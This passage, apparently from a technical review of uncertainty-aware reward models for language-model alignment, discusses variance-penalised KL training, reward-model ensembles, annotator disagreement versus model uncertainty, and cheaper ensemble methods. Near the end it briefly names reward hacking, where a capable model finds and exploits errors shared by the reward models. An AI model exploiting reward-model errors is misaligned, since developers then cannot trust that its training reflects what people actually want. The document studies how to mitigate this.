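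This was a hard test for the judges because only about 3% of the answers were correct. A stronger language model would give them more correct answers to choose from, and the rules might then differ more.

### Penalizing variance during training

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses variance to increase the penalty on the language model for producing an uncertain response more often, rather than to lower the response's score. Its method multiplies each response's contribution to the usual KL penalty by the variance of that response's score. The penalty for making a response more common by the same amount is therefore eight times as large with a variance of 4 as with a variance of 0.5.

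The researchers tested seven combinations of language model and reward source. For each combination, they trained 80 models with each method and measured how much the average true reward varied across the 80 runs. The variance was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the new method, while the average hardly changed. When they trained GPT-2, a very old language model, with their ten-headed reward model, the variance fell from 0.076 to 0.012. The share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%.

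These results show that training runs became more consistent, but not that the language models improved on average. All 80 GPT-2 runs used the same ten heads, so the variance measures how much reinforcement learning varies when the reward models stay fixed, not how much the results would change with new comparisons or annotators.

The definition of true reward limits the results further. For GPT-2, it was the score from another, larger reward model. In the other six combinations, a language-model judge gave each response a range of scores for how much different people might like it. The training reward was a random draw from this range, and the true reward was the range's midpoint. This setup guarantees that the errors average out to zero and that the judge has no bias, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a shared error.

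A stronger penalty could also explain part of the improvement. In the published algorithm, ordinary training multiplies the KL penalty by 1. The variance of the ten heads' scores averaged more than 4, so the new method penalized change several times more strongly overall. That alone would tend to keep the runs closer to the starting model and to one another. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving ordinary training an equally strong average penalty.

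The method protects even less against shared errors than an ordinary KL penalty does. If all ten heads give a bad response similarly high scores, the variance of those scores is close to zero, and so is the penalty for making the response more common.

### Disagreement among people is not uncertainty in the model

Some recent reward models predict a variance for each response from a single network. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, this variance represents how much people's opinions of a response differ. The model assumes that opinions of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that someone prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

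Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the standard deviations are.

To fix the scale, the researchers add two labels for each response. One records whether its quality is above a low threshold, and the other whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 50% chance of passing the high one, its quality has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the chance of passing the low threshold is 98% instead, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 1.

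The extra labels came from a public reward model or from language-model judges. In one comparison on a subset of MultiPref, a model trained with labels from one of the language-model judges reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. Some of the improvement on RewardBench may come from the judge's knowledge of which responses are good rather than from a better estimate of the variance.

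In best-of-n, ranking responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution gave higher gold scores than ranking them by a higher quantile. The 16th percentile, for example, is the mean minus one standard deviation. This formula resembles one of the ensemble rules, but the standard deviation here measures how much people are predicted to disagree, while in an ensemble it measures how much the trained reward models disagree.

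Uncertainty in a reward model's estimates and disagreement among annotators can vary independently. If ten annotators split evenly over a response, the standard error of the estimated split is about 16 percentage points. With 10,000 annotators, it is half a point. The larger sample leaves almost no uncertainty about the split, but people disagree as much as before. Conversely, a reward model's score for an unusual response may be very uncertain even if everyone would dislike the response.

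Penalizing the model's uncertainty is meant to avoid mistakes, whereas penalizing disagreement among people favors uncontroversial responses, even when the model correctly predicts that many people would love a controversial one. Whether that is desirable depends on what the developer wants, and more data won't settle it. The predicted standard deviation is also an estimate from one trained network, so it could change with a new seed or be wrong for unfamiliar responses, and the prediction itself wouldn't reveal this.

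*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the model's uncertainty with an ensemble and annotator disagreement with three simulated annotators, and gives each its own weight in the penalty. A developer could therefore penalize the model's uncertainty without penalizing controversial responses, but results from simulated annotators don't show how well this would work with real people.

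### Cheaper ensembles and what they give up

Five reward models take about five times as much computing power to train and run as one. A pretraining ensemble takes far more, because the developer also has to pretrain five language models. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models so that others could skip this step, but T5 is now too old to be of much practical use.

Sharing most of the weights across an ensemble saves a lot of computing time and storage. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, training the first reward model took 51 hours on four graphics processors, and training all ten heads took another 7. Training ten separate models would have taken about 510 hours at the same rate, and storing them would have taken about 90 gigabytes instead of 9. But the heads can't differ as much as separate models could, because they share one frozen language model.

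Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ more than that. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights throughout the network for each member. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a typical LoRA module might add 65,536 weights, or 0.4%. Each member therefore takes little extra storage, but it still has to score every response separately.

In weight averaging, the developer fine-tunes several reward models, averages their weights and keeps only the resulting model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. But with only one model, the developer can't measure disagreement, so they can't take the minimum score across models or penalize variance. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work they knew of on LoRA ensembles and weight averaging used only models with the same pretraining, which in their own experiments were less diverse than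 models with different pretraining.

One larger reward model may be as good a use of the same budget. Five of the 770-million-parameter models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained have 3.9 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than one of their largest. These are the best-of-n win rates for pretraining ensembles, using the mean, and for a single model of the next size up:

| Reward models | Total parameters | Summaries | Assistant replies |
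|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 220 million | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| One of 770 million | 0.8 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five of 770 million | 3.9 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The single larger model did better in three of the four comparisons and was cheaper to run. An ensemble makes more sense for a developer who already uses the largest suitable pretrained model, or who wants to measure disagreement as well as improve the average score.

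We can't tell from the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here whether the same holds for current systems, because those experiments involved optimizing or sampling from language models with at most 7 billion parameters. Larger reward models might share fewer errors, but a more capable language model might also be better at finding the ones that remain.
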